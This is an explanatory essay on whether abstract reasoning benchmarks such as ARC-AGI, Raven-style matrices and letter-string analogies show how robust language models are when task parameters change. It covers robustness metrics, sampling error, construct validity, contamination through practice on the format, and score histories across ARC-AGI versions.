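# Whether abstract reasoning benchmarks reveal how robust language models are to changes in task parameters

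## What abstract reasoning benchmarks ask, and what it means to change a task's parameters

An abstract reasoning benchmark is a collection of puzzles in which the solver sees a few examples of an unfamiliar pattern, works out the rule behind them and applies it to a new case. Psychologists have used such puzzles to measure human intelligence for decades, and AI researchers adopted them because they require very little outside knowledge. Researchers now give them to language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The models usually receive the puzzles as strings of numbers or letters.

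A model's score is the percentage of puzzles it solved in one fixed set. The score does not show whether the model would still succeed if someone changed the colours, made the puzzles bigger or altered the rule. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, warn that if accuracy falls when a task varies, scores on standard benchmarks may be a poor guide to performance in real use.

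### Three puzzle formats

The best-known abstract reasoning benchmark is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI. François Chollet published it in 2019, when he also proposed defining intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. An ARC task consists of pairs of coloured grids, and the same unstated transformation turns the input grid into the output grid in every pair. A task usually has two to five demonstration pairs, with up to ten colours and grids of at most 30 by 30 cells (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025, *ARC-AGI-2*). The solver then receives a new input grid and must build the whole output grid, including its height and width. Answers are scored by exact match, so a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong.

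An introductory essay, *Why the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus is interesting and important for AI*, describes one of the harder tasks, in which the grids contain scattered objects of several shapes. In the outputs, L-shaped objects are blue, U-shaped ones pink and h-shaped ones red, whatever their size, rotation or position. Nobody tells the solver that shape determines colour. The particular colours carry no meaning, and according to *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2025), no task depends on facts about colours, such as orange being a mix of red and yellow.

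A language model usually gets numbers instead of the picture. *From Global to Factor-Wise Expert Composition in Discrete Diffusion Models* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an ARC task as K demonstration pairs plus one query grid, where each grid is an array of integers from 0 to 9 with H rows and W columns. Gendron, Bao and colleagues gave such arrays directly to language models in *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners*. Each colour is then a digit, and a bigger grid makes a longer text. A person can take in either a 10 by 10 grid or a 30 by 30 grid at a glance, but a model has to process nine times as many symbols for the larger one, which has 900 cells instead of 100.

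*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the first two versions of ARC-AGI share this static format, while the third uses interactive environments on 64 by 64 grids. ARC-AGI is unrelated to the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, which many tables of model results list simply as "ARC". Clark, Cowhey and colleagues released that benchmark in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (2018). It tests scientific knowledge with 7,787 grade-school science questions and has no grids.

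Raven-style matrices are an older format in which the solver sees a three-by-three grid of panels with the last one missing and picks the panel that completes the pattern, usually from eight choices. In a simple case, the panels in the top row hold one, two and three shapes, those in the middle row hold two, three and four, and the bottom row starts with three and four, so the missing panel needs five. *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (2018) introduced a program that builds such matrices from triples, each made up of a relation (such as progression), an object type (shape or line) and an attribute (such as number, size or colour). One set of triples can produce many matrices that look different but have the same underlying problem. With eight choices, a random guess is right one time in eight, and the choices can also help reveal the answer. In the original version of RAVEN,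 a popular dataset, a solver could find the right panel by picking the most common value of each attribute among the answer choices. *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks* (2022) describes this flaw, which later versions of the dataset fixed.

Letter-string analogies, which Douglas Hofstadter proposed, use letters instead of pictures. If *abcd* becomes *abce*, what does *ijkl* become? Most people answer *ijkm*, though Lewis and Mitchell note that other answers are defensible. Unlike ARC tasks, this problem requires the solver to already know the order of the alphabet, because the rule is "replace the last letter by its successor".

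### Task parameters and how they change

"Parameter" has two meanings in this field. A model's parameters are its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The "27B" in Qwen3.5-27B stands for 27 billion of them. A task parameter is a feature that a puzzle's maker can set, such as the colour of the bars or the size of the grid. Puzzles that share one rule and differ only in these settings form a task family, and each puzzle is an instance of that family.

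ARC contains almost no families in this sense. Its makers wanted every task to be unique, so that nobody could prepare for it. For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues had reviewers flag any two tasks that a single program would probably solve, and removed the overlap. This is a sensible defence against memorisation, but it means that an ARC score rests on one instance of each rule, and often on one test grid. Of the candidate tasks given to human testers, 68% had a single test pair.

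Researchers get more instances by writing generators, programs that produce new puzzles of a family along with the right answers. *ARC-TGI* (Lehmann, Khushbakht and colleagues, 2026) provides 461 generators, most of them modelled on tasks from ARC-AGI-1 and a simplified set called ARC-Mini. One is based on an ARC task in which scattered horizontal segments move into a stack at the bottom right. In the generated puzzles, the number, length and colour of the segments vary from grid to grid. The corner where the stack forms varies only between puzzles, and a solver can infer the corner from the demonstrations.

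Changes to a task's parameters fall into four kinds, and letter strings illustrate all of them. Take the successor rule from above.

- **Surface values.** The target becomes *1234* in place of *ijkl*, and the answer is *1235*. Repainting an ARC grid or renaming the people in a word problem belongs here too.
- **Size and range.** The target grows to *ijklmnop*. In a grid puzzle the counterpart is a larger grid or a greater number of objects.
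- **Noise.** An irrelevant *x* follows every letter, as in *ixjxkxlx*, and the solver has to see past it.
- **The rule or a convention behind it.** The puzzle-maker supplies a new alphabet in which *e* and *m* have swapped places. The successor of *l* is now *e*, so *ijkl* becomes *ijke*.

Of these changes, only the swapped alphabet alters what counts as correct. New symbols, longer strings and added noise all leave the rule unchanged, so a solver who has grasped it can apply it as before. With the new alphabet, the test string is still *ijkl*, but *ijkm* is now wrong. Lewis and Mitchell call such problems counterfactual tasks, and a model can fail them by doing exactly what worked on the ordinary version.

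Whether a feature of a task counts as a parameter or part of the rule depends on how a researcher describes the task family. Lehmann and colleagues treat the corner of the stack as a variable within one family, but another researcher could call "stack at the left" and "stack at the right" two rules. Neither description is wrong, so a claim that a model copes with changed parameters means little unless readers know which family it refers to.

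Changing one parameter also tends to change other things. Enlarging a grid lengthens the text. Shuffling an alphabet makes the solver count through an unfamiliar list, and *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) attributes the failures on such strings to the counting. GPT-4, a model of that period, reached roughly human accuracy on them once it could run code to count. A careless change can also make a puzzle unsolvable. One of the ARC-TGI families applies a different transformation to 3 by 3 objects than to 5 by 5 objects, so its generator ensures that the demonstrations include both. Without that check, a wrong answer could result from a flaw in the puzzle rather than in the solver's reasoning.

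### How far a test lies from the training data

A changed puzzle can be easy or hard for a model depending on its training data. Researchers therefore test models on held-out tasks, which they keep out of the training data, but these tasks vary widely in difficulty. In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) use the ARC-TGI generators to arrange types of held-out tasks in order of difficulty.

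The lowest level consists of new instances of families that the model saw in training, with colours, positions and sizes drawn from the same ranges. The next level keeps those families but moves the parameters outside the training range, for example by giving a model trained on small grids large ones. The third level uses families whose rules never occurred in training, and the highest uses a different benchmark. In more than 1,000 training and evaluation runs, Nishat and colleagues measured performance on new instances of seen families, shifts in grid size and transfer to the original ARC-AGI tasks. They did not report a separate result for new families from the same collection of generators. They also caution that moving to the original ARC-AGI tasks changes both the source of the puzzles and their difficulty, so a drop in performance there cannot be attributed to either change alone.

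Earlier research on Raven-style matrices used a similar scheme, with more exact tests of shifted ranges. *Learning to reason over visual objects* (2023) describes two tests that come with the matrices from the 2018 generator. In the "interpolation" test, the model trains on every other value of an attribute and is tested on the values in between. In the "extrapolation" test, it trains on the lower half of the range and is tested on the upper half. A model that has learned the rule "each panel has one more shape than the last" should manage both.

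A model that succeeds with new families may still fail with new parameters, so the ladder is not a strict order. ARC tests unfamiliar rules, which are fairly high on the ladder, but it has only one instance of each rule. Lehmann and colleagues gave the model Qwen3-30B about 50 instances from each of 200 families. It solved at least one instance in 148 families, but its accuracy was above 80% in only 16, so solving a single puzzle was weak evidence that it could solve the family. Gendron and colleagues point out that outsiders do not know what most commercial models were trained on, and therefore cannot tell which step of the ladder a test is on.

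### Measuring the effect of a change

Let A stand for accuracy, the share of instances that a model solves. The robustness gap is

A(original) − A(changed),

and a positive gap means that the change did harm. It is a difference between two averages, so it can hide movement underneath. If the change makes eight problems fail and another five succeed, the gap records only the net loss of three. The flip rate counts all thirteen: it is the share of problems whose result differs between the two versions, in either direction. Worst-case accuracy is stricter still. It is the share of problems that the model solves in every version tested, so one failure in any version costs the whole problem, and adding versions can only lower it.

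This example and its numbers are invented. In the task family "recolour the tallest bar", each demonstration shows grey bars of different heights on a 10 by 10 grid, and the tallest bar is red in the output. A generator makes 100 instances, and a model solves 90. The generator then makes three new versions of each instance: one with different colours, one on a 25 by 25 grid, and one with the rule reversed, so that the demonstrations recolour the shortest bar.

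| Version | Solved, out of 100 | Robustness gap | Newly wrong | Newly right | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | | | | |
| New colours | 87 | 3 points | 8 | 5 | 13% |
| Larger grids | 70 | 20 points | 22 | 2 | 24% |
| Reversed rule | 55 | 35 points | 38 | 3 | 41% |

Suppose a model solves 63 of 100 problems in all three versions (original, new colours and larger grids). Its worst-case accuracy, the share of problems it solves in every version, is 63%, although its average accuracy is 82%. The reversed-rule version is better scored separately because it has a different answer key. Its wrong answers are also worth examining, since a model that still colours the tallest bar is applying the original rule, which is a different failure from losing track of the grid.

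Real models show the same spread between average and worst case. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, built 1,600 ARC-style tasks, each with three demonstrations and ten test grids that follow the same rule. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the openly available models they tested, solved 63.48% of the test grids. It solved at least one of the ten grids on 93.21% of tasks, but all ten on only 23.17%. Faulty puzzles probably don't explain most of this gap, since the researchers checked every task by hand, and on 68.88% of tasks each of the ten grids was solved by at least one tested model. If the model had an independent 63.48% chance of solving each grid, it would solve all ten on only about 1% of tasks. Its successes therefore cluster by task, which suggests that it applies some rules reliably and many others inconsistently.

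Before reading anything into a gap, one has to allow for luck. A generator could have produced a different hundred puzzles, and the score would have come out slightly different. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error,

√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the score as a fraction and n the number of independent instances. For a score of 90% on 100 instances it is √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03, or 3 points. By the usual rule of two standard errors either way, the data are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 84% to 96%. The 3-point gap for new colours in the example is therefore well within sampling error. A comparison of two separate samples is noisier again, because both scores wobble, and the standard error of the difference between 90% and 87% is about 4.5 points.

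Because the invented versions come in matched pairs, the flips are a more sensitive test. If new colours made no difference, each of the thirteen flips would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as eight to five would happen by chance more than half the time. For larger grids, where the gap is 20 points, 22 problems went wrong and 2 came right, a split that would almost never happen by chance. Establishing a true 3-point gap at this level of accuracy with separate samples would take roughly 900 instances per version, while the hidden "semi-private" test set of ARC-AGI-1 has 100 tasks.

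All of this assumes that the instances are independent, and in robustness experiments they often are not. Ten rewordings of one question are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) addresses this by resampling whole questions, with all their rewordings, when estimating the error. Many models also generate text partly at random, so a result can flip even when the task has not changed. According to *evalci* (2026), two runs of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models, and standard errors that allow for repeated sampling of the same item can be over three times as large as the simple ones. A flip rate of 13% under new colours would mean little if the model also flipped on 12% of the original puzzles when they were rerun unchanged.

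## The assumptions needed to read a score as general reasoning

A high ARC score shows that a model produced the right grids for one set of puzzles. To conclude from it that the model reasons in general, and so would cope with other colours, sizes or rules, a reader has to make five assumptions:

1. The test tasks were new to the model.
2. Success on a few instances extends to the whole task family.
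3. The right answers came from the intended rule.
4. The test set-up did not decide the result.
5. The tested tasks resemble those the model will meet in use.

These assumptions can fail separately. A model might solve a new puzzle with a pattern that happens to work on that one grid. It might also apply the right rule to every puzzle but make bookkeeping errors. Examiners make similar assumptions about people, usually without listing them, but they have decades of experience with people to support those assumptions and much less with machines.

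### How prior knowledge and practice can buy a score

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that skill at a task is not, on its own, evidence of intelligence. A person who plays chess well must have learned it using general abilities that would also help them learn other things, but a machine can play just as well using methods that are useless for anything else.

Prior knowledge can produce a high score without general reasoning. An engineer could work out how to solve a type of IQ-test puzzle and write the solution into a program, which would then pass the test using only the engineer's intelligence. Practice can have the same effect. Chollet imagines a lookup table that stores situations with good responses and handles each new situation by copying the response to the most similar stored one. With unlimited examples, the table could master any video game, but it would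 never get better at handling unfamiliar situations. His real example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play on a restricted version with 16 of the more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people below champion level found reliable ways to beat it within days.

Chollet therefore defines the intelligence of a system as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account its priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience (its practice) and the generalisation difficulty of the tasks (roughly how far the test departs from what the system practised). If two systems begin with the same knowledge and practise equally, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent, but a score alone does not show whether those conditions hold.

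He offers this definition as a useful one, not the only valid one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply in dialogue form, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the concern that ARC ties the definition to a particular class of puzzle, so a high score may reflect skill at that class.

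The definition also requires a task to be new to the model's developers as well as to the model, since developers could otherwise build in the solution. Chollet therefore kept 200 of the original 1,000 ARC tasks private. But a model can still practise on similar puzzles. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) cites reports that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 trained on the public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. Chollet did not expect practice on those tasks to raise people's scores on the test, although he had not checked, and a model can practise on far more puzzles than a person would.

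### How much a pass is worth

Bayes' theorem gives a way to calculate how much such practice matters. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that every model is either a general reasoner or a narrow one, which has only learned tricks that fit certain puzzles, and that passing means reaching some fixed score. A general reasoner passes with probability 0.95 and a narrow one with probability 0.10. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.10 = 9.5, and a pass multiplies the odds that the model is a general reasoner by that amount:

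odds after the pass = odds before × P(pass | general) / P(pass | narrow).

An observer who gave the model a 20% chance of being general started with odds of 1 to 4. The pass raises the odds to 9.5 to 4, or a probability of about 70%.

If practising on puzzles of the same format, without seeing the test tasks, raises the narrow model's chance of passing from 0.10 to 0.70, the likelihood ratio falls to 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4. The same pass then raises the observer's estimate only from 20% to 25%.

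A second benchmark in the same format would add little evidence, because the practice would help the narrow model there too. A test with changed parameters can add more. Suppose that 90% of the general reasoners that passed the first benchmark also pass a version with larger grids, but only 20% of the narrow models do. The likelihood ratio for this step is 4.5, so the probability that a model passing both tests is a general reasoner rises from 25% to 60%.

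Real models do not divide neatly into general and narrow, and nobody knows the true probabilities. But the arithmetic shows why two people can accept the same score and still interpret it differently, since they may disagree about how well a narrow model would have done.

### Whether models misunderstand as people do

A person who can define a haiku almost certainly understands what one is. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that such limited evidence is enough because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, regular ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions will reveal the error. Exams depend on this regularity, so a model that misunderstands a concept in a way no examiner has thought of could still pass.

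Formally, an interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that labels each possible example or definition of it as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is *f\**, and *F*ₕ is the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone set is a minimal set of questions for which *f\** is the only interpretation in *F*ₕ that gives every correct answer, so a person who gets them all right must have understood the concept. The test is valid for models if their own set of possible interpretations, *F*ₗ, equals *F*ₕ, or more generally if every mistaken interpretation a model might have is one that people might have too. Mancoridis and colleagues say that a model has Potemkin understanding when it answers the keystone questions correctly but holds an interpretation other than *f\**.

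A model could solve an ARC task using a rule other than the intended one. In the invented task "recolour the tallest bar", the bars stand on the bottom edge of the grid, and the model receives the grid as text, row by row from the top. The first coloured cell in the text therefore always belongs to the tallest bar, so a model could solve every such grid by recolouring the column containing that cell. A person looking at the picture would be unlikely to think of this rule. If the bars hung from the top edge instead, the same rule would recolour the leftmost bar.

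To look for Potemkins in practice, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then asked them to use the concepts they had defined by classifying examples, producing new ones and editing existing ones. The reported failure rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for producing and 0.40 for editing. The researchers doubled the classification error rate so that random guessing would score 1, so a rate of 0.55 means that the models misjudged about 27 or 28 of every 100 examples.

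That is still a large gap between defining a concept and using it. The claim that people would not fail in this way is less secure, because the researchers support it with examples of the errors rather than scores from a human control group, which would be stronger evidence. The models are also several generations old, and one of the problems was already less severe in some of them. In a separate test, models had to judge whether their own examples fitted a concept. GPT-4o scored 0.64, where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is chance, while o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, scored 0.03. But o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o (0.66 against 0.46) on a broader automated test that also compared a model's answers with its own grading, so consistency about one set of concepts evidently did not carry over to everything else.

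Mancoridis and colleagues concede that if a model answers 95% of a random sample of exam questions correctly, it should also answer about 95% of another random sample from the same source. This holds whether or not the model understands anything. But the inference extends to changed parameters only if the original sample included them, and ARC is a poor sample of any one task family because it has only one instance of most rules. Chollet formally defines skill at a task as an average over all the test situations the task could produce. He suggested an alternative to ARC's format in which a solver requests new inputs for the same task until it answers them reliably, and its score depends on how much feedback it needed.

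Such a test would also need to cover a suitable range. Chollet uses "robustness" to mean local generalisation, which is the ability to handle new cases from a known range within a task. He designed ARC to measure broad generalisation, which extends to unfamiliar tasks. People who have the broader ability normally have the narrower one too, but this has to be checked for models, because a model that solves unfamiliar puzzles may not handle larger copies of the puzzles it has solved.

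### What a failure shows

A wrong answer also does not necessarily show that a model lacks the rule. In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, their use of it. Tired or distracted people make grammatical mistakes without forgetting the grammar. Likewise, a person who knows how to do long multiplication will probably fail to multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head, because the task exceeds their working memory.

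Language models run into obstacles of this kind too. On letter-string problems with shuffled alphabets, GPT-4's performance recovered once it could run code to count. The required answer format can also be an obstacle. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found that 21.1% of the language-model benchmarks they reviewed required structured answers, such as JSON, which can be hard for models to produce whatever the task. They recommend testing that skill separately and allowing retries. They also cite a study in which a model's best results came from answers it was unlikely to produce, so it could do the tasks but seldom did.

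Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, argue from occasional successes. They described invented languages to several models without giving examples, and chose rules that conflict with common patterns in ordinary text. Many attempts failed, but some translations matched the answer key exactly. The researchers argue that a model relying only on surface patterns could not have produced these translations, and suggest that one bottleneck may be control over which patterns guide the output, rather than a lack of knowledge. They present this as proof that such abstraction exists, which does not establish how often a user could rely on it. Yun, Sun and Pavlick (2025), in *What is an "Abstract Reasoner"?*, consider the meaning of "abstract reasoner" unsettled, and hold that poor results on an unfamiliar task need not show that a model lacks abstract reasoning.

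With the invented probabilities above, a general reasoner fails with probability 0.05 and an unpractised narrow one with probability 0.90, so a failure is 18 times as likely from the narrow reasoner. If an awkward answer format makes half of all general reasoners fail, the ratio drops to 0.90/0.50, or 1.8, and a failure becomes almost uninformative.

Researchers can check for such an obstacle by removing it. If accuracy recovers when the model gets a shorter input or a tool for counting, it probably had the rule and failed to carry it out. But a defender can always propose another hidden obstacle, and then no failure would count as evidence. A competence that never shows under ordinary changes also has little practical value where the model has to work as it stands. Someone who enlarges a table and gets a wrong total is no better off because the model has the rule for addition. The difference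 between lacking a rule and failing to carry it out still matters to anyone trying to fix the problem, since supplying a calculator is usually easier than teaching a missing rule.

The set-up can raise or lower scores. Chollet originally allowed three attempts at each test grid, and a model that gets one attempt will tend to score lower. The creators of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, gave their model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would prefer to build such help into the benchmark, so that everyone tests under the same conditions.

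Experiments that check a benchmark's validity by changing its questions are open to the same objection. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined their own experiments of this kind, which covered two models and five safety benchmarks. They identified five types of failure in the testing process that could produce a finding by themselves and would not be visible in the reported numbers. After they applied a six-point quality check, none of their results counted as confirmatory. This is a small case study, but it is a reason to check how the altered tasks were presented and scored whenever a study reports a robustness gap.

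### What reviews of benchmark validity found

In psychology, a test's construct validity is the extent to which it measures what it claims to measure. This includes whether the tasks represent all of the ability in question and whether scores predict later performance outside the test.

The most detailed review is by Bean and colleagues. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search, automated screening and manual checks reduced these to 445 articles that introduced or substantially modified a benchmark. Twenty-nine experts then assessed them. About 18.5% concerned reasoning.

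| Feature | Share of benchmark articles |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Almost half of the definitions (47.8%) concerned a concept whose meaning researchers dispute. In addition, 12.3% of benchmarks relied entirely on questions that were readily available, and another 27.0% did so in part. Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk with AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. Contestants have no calculators, so the problem-setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on AIME problems would therefore not predict how it handles the same problems with larger numbers.

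The review has limits. Two people assessed each article in a sample of 46, and their agreement was only moderate. The review also covers only conference papers, so it omits benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Chollet's 2019 paper could not have qualified, because it reported no language-model results. The percentages describe common practice in the field, not the validity of ARC.

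Other papers give a similar picture. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a review of 84 academic and industry papers, of which 83% covered technical performance, 30% covered human-centred evaluation and only 15% covered both. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that a survey of earlier reviews for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre identified nine systemic problems, including poor construct validity and the gaming of tests. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) finds that research directly assessing the validity of AI benchmarks is still scarce. It calls on developers to publish results for each question, so that outsiders can see which questions a model got right or wrong as well as its average score.

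Model size may explain much of the agreement between reasoning benchmarks, so that agreement doesn't show that they all measure the same ability. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) examined results from a large public leaderboard and found that larger models tend to do better at almost everything. The main common factor that standard methods extract from the scores appears to represent model size. His statistical model, which accounts for size separately, predicted scores on benchmarks outside its data more accurately than earlier methods based on scaling laws.

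People's scores on intelligence tests predict their success at many other mental tasks. When Chollet proposed ARC, he took this correlation as supporting evidence that a system able to solve ARC would be widely useful. The correlation comes from human test-takers, so applying it to models raises the question of whether they succeed and fail as people do. Chollet called his claims "highly speculative", listed ARC's validity as not yet established, and proposed to study how scores relate to real-world usefulness once AI systems could solve the tasks.

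## Scores on held-out tasks: ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

The makers of ARC-AGI have worked hardest to meet the first of the five assumptions, that the test tasks are new to the model. They publish some tasks so that people can learn the format, but take official scores only from hidden tasks. Those scores have risen fast. When the third version came out in March 2026, no leading model reached 1% on it. In September, one model scored 62.7% with one set of testing software and 99.9% with another.

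### Public, semi-private and private tasks

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, runs the benchmark and divides each version's tasks into public, semi-private and private sets. Anyone can download the public tasks, so a high score on them may come from memory. The foundation tests commercial models on the semi-private tasks, which are unpublished. It has to send these tasks to the developers' own computers, where the models run, and Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) accept in *ARC Prize 2025* that this carries some risk of a leak. The foundation uses the private tasks to decide its yearly competition and shares them with only a few partners.

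The semi-private set has 100 tasks in ARC-AGI-1, 120 in ARC-AGI-2 and 55 games in ARC-AGI-3. In the first two versions, a solver now gets two attempts at each test grid.

The foundation often states that people can solve 100% of the tasks, meaning that at least one person solved each task. A typical person may still fail many of them. Two people took the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every task. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public attempted each task, and at least two people solved every task in the final sets. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the third version, describes a similar filter. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered it for inclusion only if at least two of them finished every level, so a game could be considered even if the other eight failed.

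According to the same paper, people take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 task.

### Scores on the first two versions

The first competition on ARC-AGI-1 took place in 2020 and drew 913 teams. The winning program solved about 20% of the private tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written grid operations. In 2024 an entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, which briefly retrains a model on each task's demonstrations before it attempts the task.

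OpenAI's o3 overtook these specialised programs in December 2024. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), it scored 87.5% on the semi-private set, which served as a check on overfitting (learning details of the training examples that do not carry over to new cases). Chollet called the result a breakthrough. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked whether it was evidence that o3 is intelligent or that ARC-AGI is a poor measure of intelligence.

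ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. Its tasks need more steps of reasoning than those of the first version and often combine several rules. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* reports that o3 at a high-effort setting returned answers to only 15 of the 120 semi-private tasks and got 6% of those right. ARC Prize considered the sample too small to be representative and treated the figure as an upper bound at best. By December 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 37.6%, the best result that ARC Prize had verified for a commercial model without extra software. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July 2026, and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol also scores above 90% on both versions.

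With 120 tasks, the standard error of a 90.4% score is about 2.7 points, so small differences between the top models could be due to chance. The rise in scores is far too large for chance to explain. Each task has its own rule, so a model that solves nine in ten must be able to work out many different rules from a few examples and apply them. It is harder to establish how unfamiliar those rules are to the model.

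### Practice on the format

Even when the test tasks are hidden, a developer can train a model on similar puzzles, and the paper *ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple way to do this. The developer asks a model to invent and solve new ARC-style tasks, checks the solutions automatically, trains the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeats the process, which can produce millions of tasks. If the hidden tasks resemble the public ones, many will then be similar to tasks the model has practised, although it has never seen the hidden tasks themselves.

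The foundation believes that something like this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Its main evidence is a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of integers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, but the model wrote "Target is Green (3)" in its reasoning and called 6 magenta. ARC's mapping of integers to colours is arbitrary, so the model had evidently been trained on ARC data.

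This is good evidence of exposure but weak evidence that the exposure improved scores. The public tasks have been online since 2019, and a model could pick up the colour codes from a handful of them without becoming better at finding rules. Chollet and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the exposure was deliberate or measure how much it helped. The latest language models still do poorly on ARC-AGI-1 when they answer without a reasoning stage, so reading about ARC is evidently not enough to solve it. Intensive training on the tasks can achieve more. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports that a 75-million-parameter model trained only on ARC data reached that score on the public evaluation tasks.

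Practice on a format makes a pass weaker evidence, as in the earlier calculation with Bayes' theorem, though nobody knows by how much. The score still has some value because a model has to find the right rule for each hidden task. People also get better at puzzles with practice.

For ARC-AGI-3 the foundation therefore published only 25 games and kept 110 hidden, half of them semi-private and half private. It also made the hidden games harder and gave them many mechanics that never appear in the public ones. Training a model on imitations of the public games helps it less with the hidden ones than the same method would have on ARC-AGI-2, though the model would still learn the controls, the look of the screen and the habit of exploring.

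### The games of ARC-AGI-3

An ARC-AGI-3 task is a small video game without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and chooses one action per turn. The available actions vary by game and can include up to five keys, an undo command and a click on any cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help. The official prompt tells a model that it is playing a game and should win, but the model has to discover what the actions do and what counts as winning.

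Each game has several levels. The first is easy and introduces the basic mechanics, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers excluded letters, numbers, familiar pictures such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". They also ran automated players that moved at random, and accepted a level only if such a player would solve it no more than once in 10,000 tries.

The score measures how few actions a model needs as well as how far it gets. If a human takes *h* actions to complete a level and the model takes *a*, the model's score for the level is

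(*h*/*a*)²,

with a small, capped bonus for beating the human. A model that needs 100 actions where the human needed 10 has an efficiency of one tenth, and squaring it gives 1%. Twice as many actions as the human earns 25%. Later levels carry more weight, so in a game with five levels the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the fifth for 5/15.

This formula can rank a model above another that solved more of the game. Suppose that one model finishes all five levels but always uses twice as many actions as the human, while another matches the human on the first three levels and never finishes the fourth. The first model scores 25%, and the second scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. A low score may therefore come from using more actions than the human as well as from failing to understand the rules. To save money, official runs also stop once a model has used about five times the human number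 of actions on a level. The model in the example with 100 actions would therefore be stopped at about 50 and score zero, and the lowest score for a completed level is about 4%.

The human standard for each level is the upper median among those who completed it, so if five people finished, the third-best performance sets the standard. Someone who gives up scores zero on the remaining levels but does not lower the standard. This helps to explain how people can be said to solve 100% of the games while the average tester scores far lower. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that average at 48% on the public games, using public gameplay records. Alberto's claim that humans reliably score above 90% is hard to reconcile with this estimate. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure, but it based its estimate on recorded play.

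At launch, the foundation scored models against the second-best of the ten testers, a stricter standard than it used later. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6, and the April revision of the paper gives 0.50%, so the earliest published scores are not strictly comparable with later ones.

Even so, scores have risen sharply since then. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games in July 2026, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% later that month. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness.

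### How much of the score belongs to the harness

A harness is the software that controls what a model sees, what it remembers and which tools it may use during a test. On ARC-AGI-2, the foundation verified a harness from the company Poetiq that had Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly revise its answers. With it, the model's score rose from 31% to 54%, and the cost per task rose from $0.81 to $31.

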